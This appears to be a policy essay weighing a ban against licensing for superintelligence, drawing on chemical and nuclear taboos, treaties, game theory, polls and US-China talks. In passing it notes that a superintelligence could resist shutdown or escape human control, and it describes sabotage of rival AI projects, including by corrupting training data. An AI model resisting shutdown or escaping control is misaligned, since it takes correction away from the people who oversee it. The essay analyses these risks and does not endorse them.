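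### Why armies left gas unused

In *Norms and Deterrence*, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald say they think fear of retaliation explains only part of the restraint. They point out that the United States didn't use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been extremely effective. They see no threat that Japan would have replied in kind. They also cite the Korean War and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria.

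Despite the stigma against chemical weapons, Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who couldn't retaliate. So the stigma seems to have restrained some governments some of the time.

Price and Tannenwald's point about preparation is probably the most relevant to AI. Armies were not ready for chemical warfare in 1939, partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. An officer who never expects to use a weapon has little reason to train with it or ask for money for it. Supporters of a ban hope for something similar with superintelligence. But the stigma didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from each making tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons during the Cold War.

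The taboo also took a long time to form. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, before any army had used them on a large scale, but by 1915 European armies were gassing each other. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price compares the rule at that time to a dotted line that became a solid red one over the century. The longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it.

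Even violations can strengthen a taboo if the violators are ashamed of them. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility, and Price (2013) argued that the denials and the outcry reinforced the norm. Another Price article, *The World's Red Line* (2013), observes that the attack prompted foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Still, chemical attacks in Syria continued for years. A norm against gas can survive such violations, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive its first violation.

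### The nuclear taboo and the surveys

Nuclear weapons had no such stigma at first. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Price and Tannenwald date the stigma to the arrival of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. It then spread to all nuclear weapons, including small ones that would do less damage than a large conventional raid.

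They argue that deterrence can't explain why the United States held back during its first ten years with the bomb, when it had little retaliation to fear. It went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Taiwan's offshore islands without using the bomb. They accept that morality wasn't the only reason, since American leaders were also short of bombs and doubted how well they would work. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that the most important restraint is that people think of nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones. This adds moral feeling to Schelling's point about differences in kind.

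Survey experiments have cast doubt on how deep that feeling goes. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better than conventional ones at destroying an important target. Most people who opposed using them seemed to worry that it would set a precedent for other countries to use them against the United States or its allies. This worry is closer to Schelling's fear of losing a useful rule than to shame.

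Two of the three researchers then designed a harder test, meant to recreate the choice President Truman faced in 1945 (Sagan and Valentino, 2017, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*). In July 2015, they gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story in which an Iranian attack on an American warship killed 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The president could send troops to Tehran, which might kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

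About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Almost 60% still approved when the number rose to two million, Scott Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017). A larger share would have approved of a conventional bombing campaign that killed 100,000 civilians. The difference might reflect some remaining aversion to nuclear weapons, but most respondents supported using them anyway.

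In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) adapted the story for 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. They varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and in one version left the number out. More people accepted a nuclear strike as the number of threatened troops rose, but support for killing two million civilians was significant even when only 100 troops were expected to die. Slovic and colleagues also warn that a strike that appals people when considered alone can seem acceptable as the lesser evil when compared with a deadlier one. A government could similarly defend its own superintelligence project by telling voters that a rival's would be worse.

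There are good reasons not to treat these surveys as proof that the taboo is a myth. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the surveys use fictitious stories that leave out real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, published in *International Organization*, calls this line of research theoretically problematic. Allies may also be less forgiving than American voters. Schwartz (2024) quotes an earlier prediction that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt that it was just.

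But the surveys do show how much answers depend on whether a question mentions the downside of obeying the rule. In 2015, only 46% of Americans still thought that bombing Japan had been right. Yet when respondents in another survey had to weigh a bombing against 20,000 American lives, many who would disapprove of Hiroshima in general must have approved. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, like the general question about Hiroshima, leaves out the downside. Support for waiting might be much lower if respondents read that China was six months from success, or that a superintelligence could probably cure their child's cancer.

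### Two treaties on nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, combines a ban with permitted uses. Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they can build reactors and use nuclear technology in medicine if they accept inspections. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that countries had never before voluntarily given an international body this much control. Nearly every country has joined. The treaty lets five countries keep the weapons they already had but obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament.

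The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, forbids every member to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Its supporters hoped to stigmatize the weapons, as campaigners had done with landmines. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so in practice the treaty mostly binds countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

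The 2017 treaty condemns nuclear weapons more clearly, but so far the older treaty has probably done more to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and many of those countries had a powerful ally to protect them, so the older treaty's record doesn't necessarily show that inspections work better than shame. Stigma may also work slowly. Some banks and pension funds now refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, for example.

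The older treaty relies on prohibition as well as licensing. Inspectors can allow a country to run a reactor, but they can't give it permission to build a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be to forbid superintelligence and inspect everything below it, which is roughly what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does. A law that licensed superintelligence would be more like the exception for the five nuclear powers, which other countries have resented for decades. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects any such exception and calls for treaties that stop governments, as well as companies, from building superintelligence.

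Finke considers a pessimistic case in which no member of an AI treaty can switch off another's AI chips. He concludes that great powers would then comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. He adds that reputation matters most to a country that still gains from trading with others. A government that expected superintelligence to make it rich and secure on its own would have much less reason to care what other countries thought.

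### Would superintelligence become shameful?

The gas and nuclear taboos developed under conditions that AI doesn't share.

| | Poison gas | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had seen | Gas attacks in the First World War | Two destroyed cities and many tests | Nothing yet |
| What people mainly condemn | Using it | Using them | Building it |
| How a violation comes to light | Victims fall ill | The explosion is obvious | Perhaps only once the system acts |
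| Related technology in ordinary use | Chlorine for clean water | Reactors and medical isotopes | Chatbots and coding assistants |

The distinction between using a weapon and building it matters most. Nuclear-armed states obeyed the taboo against use while they built tens of thousands of warheads, and their weapons laboratories had little trouble hiring physicists. A taboo that works only after the weapon exists would come too late for superintelligence. Browne points out that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could resist being shut down.

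A technology can be stigmatized before it exists. Most scientists disapproved of cloning a human being before anyone had tried it. But people could easily picture a cloned baby, whereas superintelligence is hard to picture and the existing systems most like it are helpful. Someone who has used a chatbot to understand a medical diagnosis won't readily see the next version as similar to nerve gas. Chlorine is useful too, but its use as a weapon could be stigmatized separately because filling a trench with gas is plainly different from cleaning water. A developer might move from a useful assistant to a superintelligence with the same staff, the same methods and more chips, and an engineer might not know which of the two she was working on.

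Companies could exploit this by changing their vocabulary. If "superintelligence" became stigmatized, they would drop the word from job advertisements and could continue the same work as research into better assistants. The United States made this sort of argument even about gas, when it used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the Geneva Protocol didn't cover it.

AI researchers at the leading companies are very well paid, and many people admire them. Some of these researchers believe that they will cure diseases or that they are protecting the world from a less careful competitor, and they may feel no shame at all. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they similarly feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

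Stigma would only have to persuade a small number of people. Scher counts one or two thousand technical staff at the top AI companies, and they know one another, read the same papers and often change employers. When Hinton and Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, they showed these researchers that they disapproved of building superintelligence. A ban would express that disapproval more forcefully and give an uneasy employee a simple reason to refuse to work on it.

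If only some researchers refused, though, the most worried would leave first, and those who stayed would be the least troubled by the danger. A secret project might then have fewer good engineers but almost nobody inclined to stop it. Stigma can also lead governments to hide a program instead of ending it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

### Does a licence make the goal respectable?

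Opponents of licensing can argue that a licence would prevent the stigma from forming. A government that is willing to approve superintelligence under the right conditions has accepted that building it is a reasonable aim. The developer can show its licence to investors and recruits. Auditors, lawyers and officials build careers around licensing, and the public debate turns to which safety tests are good enough. Anyone who still thinks the project is wrong has to explain why the government allows it.

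Licensing can also create stigma, as it does in medicine. An unlicensed surgeon is a criminal. Respectable doctors won't work with him, and he can't easily get a hospital post, insurance or controlled drugs. An AI licensing law could isolate unlicensed developers in the same way if it required cloud companies and chip suppliers to check for a licence before doing business with them. Engineers who valued their careers would then have a strong reason to avoid unlicensed firms.

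Both arguments are probably right, because a licence raises the status of developers who have it and lowers the status of those who don't. Whether that helps depends on which developers are dangerous. If reckless outsiders are the main threat, making the licensed companies more respectable does little harm and may draw talent towards the most careful developers. If the leading companies are the threat, the licence gives them prestige they could use to hire the people they need.

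Medicine is also a slightly misleading comparison, since hardly anyone objects to surgery when a qualified surgeon does it. Many supporters of a ban object to superintelligence whoever builds it, so a licence wouldn't reassure them.

An activity's reputation depends on more than whether it is legal. Tobacco companies have a terrible reputation even though their product is legal, and millions of Americans kept drinking during Prohibition with little shame. In both cases, what people already believed about the harm seems to have mattered more than whether the activity was legal. A ban on superintelligence would carry more stigma if most researchers already thought that building it was wrong. If they thought the ban was foolish, they might even treat colleagues who broke it as heroes.

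## How each gives way under competition

Either a ban or a licensing regime can fail if governments or companies think a less careful rival is about to build superintelligence. Even an engineer who would be ashamed to build it might do so for the same reason. The temptation depends mostly on how much a rival could gain by breaking the rules and how soon the others would notice.

### A game between two rivals

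Suppose two equally capable governments decide each year whether to hold back from superintelligence or race towards it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R that year. If both race, each gets P, which is lower. A government that races while the other holds back gets T. Once the other government notices, it races too, and they never trust each other again.

Each government also cares less about the future than the present. If its weight on the future, δ, is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks the agreement will collapse anyway, has a low δ.

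Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking away is worth T in the first year and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is therefore worth at least as much as breaking away when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If R = 6, P = 2 and T = 10, a weight δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain restraint. If T is 30 instead, δ has to be about 0.86. These payoffs, like all those below, are only illustrative. Secrecy raises the requirement further, because a cheat collects T every year until the other side finds out. If that takes n years, δⁿ has to reach the same threshold.

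| Payoff from breaking away (T) | Weight needed if the rival notices after 1 year | After 3 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The formula applies only if the other side can still respond. If a superintelligence let its owner stop every rival from responding, the owner would receive T forever. As long as T was larger than R, restraint would then be the worse choice, however patient the owner was.

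A licence lets both sides keep earning money from better models, which raises R. If R is 6 under a ban and 8 under a licence, and T stays at 10, the licence lowers the required weight from 0.5 to 0.25. But a licensed developer works much closer to superintelligence, so it could break away faster and gain more before anyone reacted. If the licence also raises T to 30, the required weight is about 0.79, worse than the 0.5 under a ban. A strict ban keeps everyone further from superintelligence and gives inspectors more time. Whether a licence holds up better than a ban depends on how close to superintelligence it lets developers go.

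### When winning would destroy the winner

If both governments believe that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it and die, T falls below R, so neither has a reason to race while the other holds back. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call this a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Each side does better by doing the same as the other, so joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

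A government may still race out of fear that its rival will. Suppose T is only 4, R and P are still 6 and 2, and a government that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. Holding back is then the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back too. It might race despite the danger because it trusts its own engineers to keep control more than it trusts the rival's.

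Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to find out how afraid governments would have to be. In their model, two states choose once between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make development completely safe. The key number is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give these results:

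- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Human extinction is presumably more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so a government that accepted the 15% figure should stop, even if no other government does. Governments haven't stopped, which suggests they don't believe it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Even people who take the danger seriously may keep building. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter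 than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Roussel's model supports a ban less than it appears to. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, more slowly but without risk. That resembles a perfect licensing system more than a prohibition, under which nobody would win. The preprint's evidence that governments are becoming more afraid is also mostly from 2023 and 2024, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

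### Loosening by degrees and breaking at once

Competition tends to weaken licensing gradually. Officials can raise the threshold for needing a licence, exempt a favoured kind of model or let companies do more of the checking, and each change may look reasonable. A ban has fewer parts to adjust, although the draft treaty allows exceptions. A government that can't get a ban relaxed may secretly break it or withdraw from the treaty.

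American aviation shows how a licence can weaken while remaining compulsory. In December 2010, Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling short-haul jet. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of them, Boeing decided to quickly update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining pilots in simulators, so Boeing had a strong reason to present the changes as small.

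The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks, and it handed more of them to Boeing during work on the 737 MAX. Boeing gave a piece of the aircraft's software much more power to push the nose down, and left the software dependent on a single sensor at a time. Important FAA officials didn't know how much the software had changed. In October 2018, Congress passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate even more. Less than a month later, the first of two MAX crashes killed 189 people. The second killed 157 in March 2019.

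Delegation wasn't the only cause, since Boeing also designed the system badly and withheld information. But no airline could have flown the MAX without a certificate, and certification didn't prevent the crashes. The Great American AI Act draft would avoid part of this problem by using outside auditors rather than the developer's own staff, although the developer would still hire them. After the crashes, the FAA grounded the aircraft for twenty months and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. A regulator that approved an uncontrollable superintelligence might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

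The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons while publicly supporting it. It signed the 1972 convention, then set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that helped turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a laboratory director defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force.

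The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so a verified ban on superintelligence should do better. Still, tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet bioweapons programme. If each of 10,000 had independently had even a 0.1% chance of exposing it, exposure would have been almost certain. A police state can evidently make that chance much smaller, so whistleblowers are a weaker safeguard in some countries than in others. Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the United States was cheating, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Without inspections, even a government that complied couldn't easily prove them wrong.

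Five members of the landmine ban left it openly. The 1997 convention forbids its members to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines, but Russia never joined. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, and two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave too. All five had given formal notice by the end of August and, after the required six months, had left by late February 2026.

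The ban didn't collapse, since about 160 countries stayed in, but it lost the members that most expected to need the weapon. A ban on superintelligence could survive many small departures and still fail if one country with enough chips left. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads by six months, so six months' notice of withdrawal would help little.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic voluntarily pledged to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

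The pledge worked like a licence in that safeguards determined whether development could continue. But Anthropic was both the applicant and the authority, and it could change the terms by publishing a new document. A company can therefore drop a conditional rule as suddenly as a ban when nobody outside it has to agree. The change is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave under a law, because a law would also stop its competitors, and a company that refuses to pause alone might be willing to pause if the others had to as well.

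These cases are too few, and too different from AI, to show which kind of rule fails more often. But they suggest that under a licence, inspectors would need to track how much checking the authority still does itself, and that under a ban, they would need to look hardest for secret work in the countries where employees are least free to report it.

### Moving abroad

A company that dislikes a national law can train its models somewhere else. Suppose a model would earn $10 billion a year and a licensing review delays it by three months, which costs the company about $2.5 billion. The chips alone for a second cluster of 100,000 H100s abroad would cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so the company would probably wait. If the authority delayed every new model, moving might become cheaper than waiting. A ban would give the company a much stronger reason to leave, because it would lose the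 whole $10 billion every year.

A country that licenses development can reduce the temptation by banning the sale of unlicensed models to its citizens, no matter where developers trained them. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign models that companies offer in the EU. A government with a ban could close its market too, but it couldn't offer to let developers back in if they applied for a license. Neither threat would deter a developer that expected a superintelligence to make customers unnecessary.

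Chip controls would work better against such a developer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that sellers of advanced chips should need a licence naming the buyer, and that authorities should be notified of every resale or move. A chip could also estimate its location from how long signals take to reach it from several known places. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip could then shut down if someone had moved it without permission.

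Developers can rent a foreign data centre over the internet without moving any chips, so export rules have to cover remote access too. In November 2026, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These measures targeted China, but a future government could use similar ones to stop American developers from escaping a ban or licensing law.

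### If China keeps going

The most common objection to American restraint is that China would carry on and win. After the Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, from Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues quote the institute's warning that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

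Competition is a serious objection to a unilateral American ban. A ban would soon use up a six-month lead, and American developers would then fall behind for as long as it lasted. Licensing would delay them less. A 90-day review, the limit in S. 5616, would use up half the lead if all other work stopped, and two such reviews would use up all of it. But a developer could work on its next model while it waited, unless that work also needed a licence. If the licensing authority approved nothing, the lead would disappear as quickly as under a ban.

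The objection also assumes that China is racing and that winning would be good for the winner. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Wu's announcement suggests otherwise, but it is one company's plan, and Anthropic alone has committed almost ten times as much to computing, though over a decade. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If so, an American sprint could persuade Beijing to start its own. Chinese spies might also steal what the American sprint produced.

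Roussel's model suggests that the country behind may be harder to persuade to pause than the leader. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, it will pause, even if its rival doesn't, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The country behind will race against a paused leader until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because the pause gives it a rare chance to overtake. An American decision to stop might not lead China to stop, even if both governments considered the danger equally serious.

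An agreement between the United States and China would answer most of the objection, provided that each could check on the other. The argument would then be about whether inspections could work, under joint licensing as well as a joint ban. An American company wouldn't want to wait for approval if it suspected that China was approving everything.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival governments can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now works at Meta. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it get far ahead, because it would fear that the rival would either conquer it or lose control of an AI that then killed everyone. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured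 destruction.

A government would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think a target couldn't easily protect itself. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one.

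In the repeated game, sabotage lowers T, the payoff from breaking away. Suppose T is 30, and a government whose project is wrecked gets only the racing payoff of 2. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the average payoff from breaking away is 16, and the weight a government must place on the future to show restraint falls from 0.86 to 0.71. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time, that weight falls to 0.29. If it succeeds more than about 86% of the time, breaking away leaves even a government that cares nothing about the future worse off.

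Sabotage may not be that reliable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a project that seemed harmless. They think a government might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would therefore be most believable late in the project, when an attack might no longer work.

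Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that its target may mistake it for a software bug. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which would help to hide an attack. A government that didn't recognise the sabotage would learn nothing about its rival's resolve. It might also blame a real bug on sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two sides to agree in advance on what each step would mean, and to build data centres far from cities in case someone bombs them.

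*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want the very abilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify it. This is a good argument against relying on promises alone, as the 2023 pause letter first asked laboratories to do, but it is weaker against the draft treaty, which provides for inspectors and authorizes attacks on forbidden projects. The paper's own plan, a standoff in which states threaten to attack each other's AI projects, would also need inspections, so that governments could avoid attacking data centres that only run chatbots. With enough inspections, the standoff would closely resemble an enforced ban, though it would lack agreed limits.

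A purely American licence would work poorly in such a standoff. If the US government licensed a project approaching superintelligence, the approval might reassure Americans, but China would see its rival endorsing a project it feared. China would have more reason to trust the licence if its own inspectors took part, as they would under the draft treaty. A ban would avoid the problem of endorsement, because the US government couldn't approve the project at all.

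### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the United States and China have not produced a shared ban or licensing system. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China said the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The US calls this a dialogue on superintelligence, or SI, but the Trump administration uses that name for AI in general.

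On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could help two separate licensing systems use similar tests, but it wouldn't require either country to reject a model that failed.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed what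 "minimal" meant, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. During the same trip, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

The two countries also remain competitors. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagree about AI chips and export controls, and the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

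An incident channel could still build some trust, and even a modest increase might matter in a trust dilemma. A government that receives prompt warnings about accidents has a little more reason to believe its rival isn't hiding something worse. But the channel depends on voluntary reports, so it wouldn't reveal a secret project. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

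## Political durability and the terms of exit

Even if a ban or licensing law withstands foreign competition, a later government may repeal it or stop enforcing it. How long the law lasts depends partly on who would fight to keep it.

### Who would defend each regime

If a licensing law were repealed, the agency's staff would lose their jobs, auditors would lose clients, and licensed companies would lose their protection from newcomers who can't afford the application. All of them would resist repeal, but they would also try to shape the rules to suit themselves.

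Airline regulation in the United States lasted for decades with the industry's help, and for much of that time it mainly served the industry. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities, and in forty years it never let a new company join the big national carriers. Most of those carriers defended the board until Congress voted in 1978 to phase out its control of routes and fares.

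A ban would have fewer organised defenders than a licensing system. No one earns a living from a superintelligence that hasn't been built, while any company that might build one could gain enormously from repeal. The public might benefit most from the ban, but people rarely contact their representatives about disasters that were avoided. Alcohol prohibition in the United States was written into the Constitution, which is much harder to change than ordinary law, yet it lasted less than fourteen years. After repeal in 1933, most states licensed alcohol sellers or ran the shops themselves.

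Some bans last. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on a completed nuclear power station, and parliament then passed a ban on nuclear power that is still in force. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010. But in 2010, with ten of the twelve reactors still running, it voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace them. Unlike Austria, Sweden had an operating nuclear industry, with workers and customers to defend it. A ban on superintelligence would probably last longer if it came before anyone was making money from the technology, although AI companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in more capable systems.

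A ban could also gain some defenders. Its inspectors would have the same reasons as licensing officials to keep their agency running. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep selling their older models while nobody could legally train a much better one, and some companies might come to like that arrangement.

Repealing a ban at least takes a visible vote. Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to act again to undo the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill. Officials can weaken a licensing system by approving more applications, without a vote by legislators. But a government can also leave a ban in place and stop enforcing it. In 2014, Congress began using its annual spending laws to stop the Justice Department from interfering with states' medical cannabis programmes, while the federal ban on cannabis remained in force.

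### What the polls ask

A ban would have few organised defenders, so it would rely heavily on public support, which is high in polls. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% supported it.

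At the end of that month, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The question was about companies, so some of those opposed might accept a government project.

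Milder proposals are even more popular. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". In September 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them to the public. The group says that 79% of voters want this. Such a rule is close to a licence because the developer must prove safety, but the question doesn't mention an agency to judge the proof.

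Americans agree more about whether to have AI safety rules than about who should write them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% wanted such rules, but only 54% thought the government should write them, and 53% thought companies should write a shared set together. A licensing agency might therefore have less support than safety standards in general.

Most of these surveys ask about one policy at a time, but people can support more than one. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in the weeks before it released the Statement on Superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe, so at least a third supported both.

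Quinnipiac did make respondents choose, but only how fast to develop powerful AI. Thirty percent chose to stop until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% chose the current pace and 5% chose to go faster. So 77% wanted to slow down or stop, but most of them preferred slowing down. A CBS News poll earlier that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

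Of these polls, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closest to presenting a choice between a ban and a licence. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. It offered them pairs of policies and gave the best objection to each policy.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
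| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when it was mandatory standards. The same people answered both questions within two days, so a change in the news can't explain the 42-point gap.

The poll did not test licensing against a ban on superintelligence. Its proposed ban was temporary and covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe, so it would stop a lot of AI that isn't superintelligent. Under the standards option, companies would have to take safety measures but wouldn't necessarily have to wait for permission. Respondents were also told that the required guardrails would address the use of AI to make bioweapons and AI's escape from human control, so anyone who believed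 the guardrails would work had little reason left to want a ban. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which supporters of either regime could endorse.

Still, the result should worry supporters of a ban, because their opponents could offer to replace the ban with safety standards or licences, much as the states did with alcohol. Opponents wouldn't have to persuade voters to leave AI unregulated, which hardly anyone wants.

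A well-organised industry can also get its way against public opinion. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the order as a clear win for industry lobbyists. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

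Democrats and Republicans differ most over international cooperation. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. A ban that depended on a treaty would face this disagreement, which a national licensing law would avoid.

### Congress after the midterms

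Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. The next day, Reuters' *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* put their Senate majority at 54 to 44 or more, with two races undecided. Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter AI laws, later put their totals at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapses, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

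A bill can pass the House with a simple majority, but most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, it would still need four Republicans. Trump could then veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

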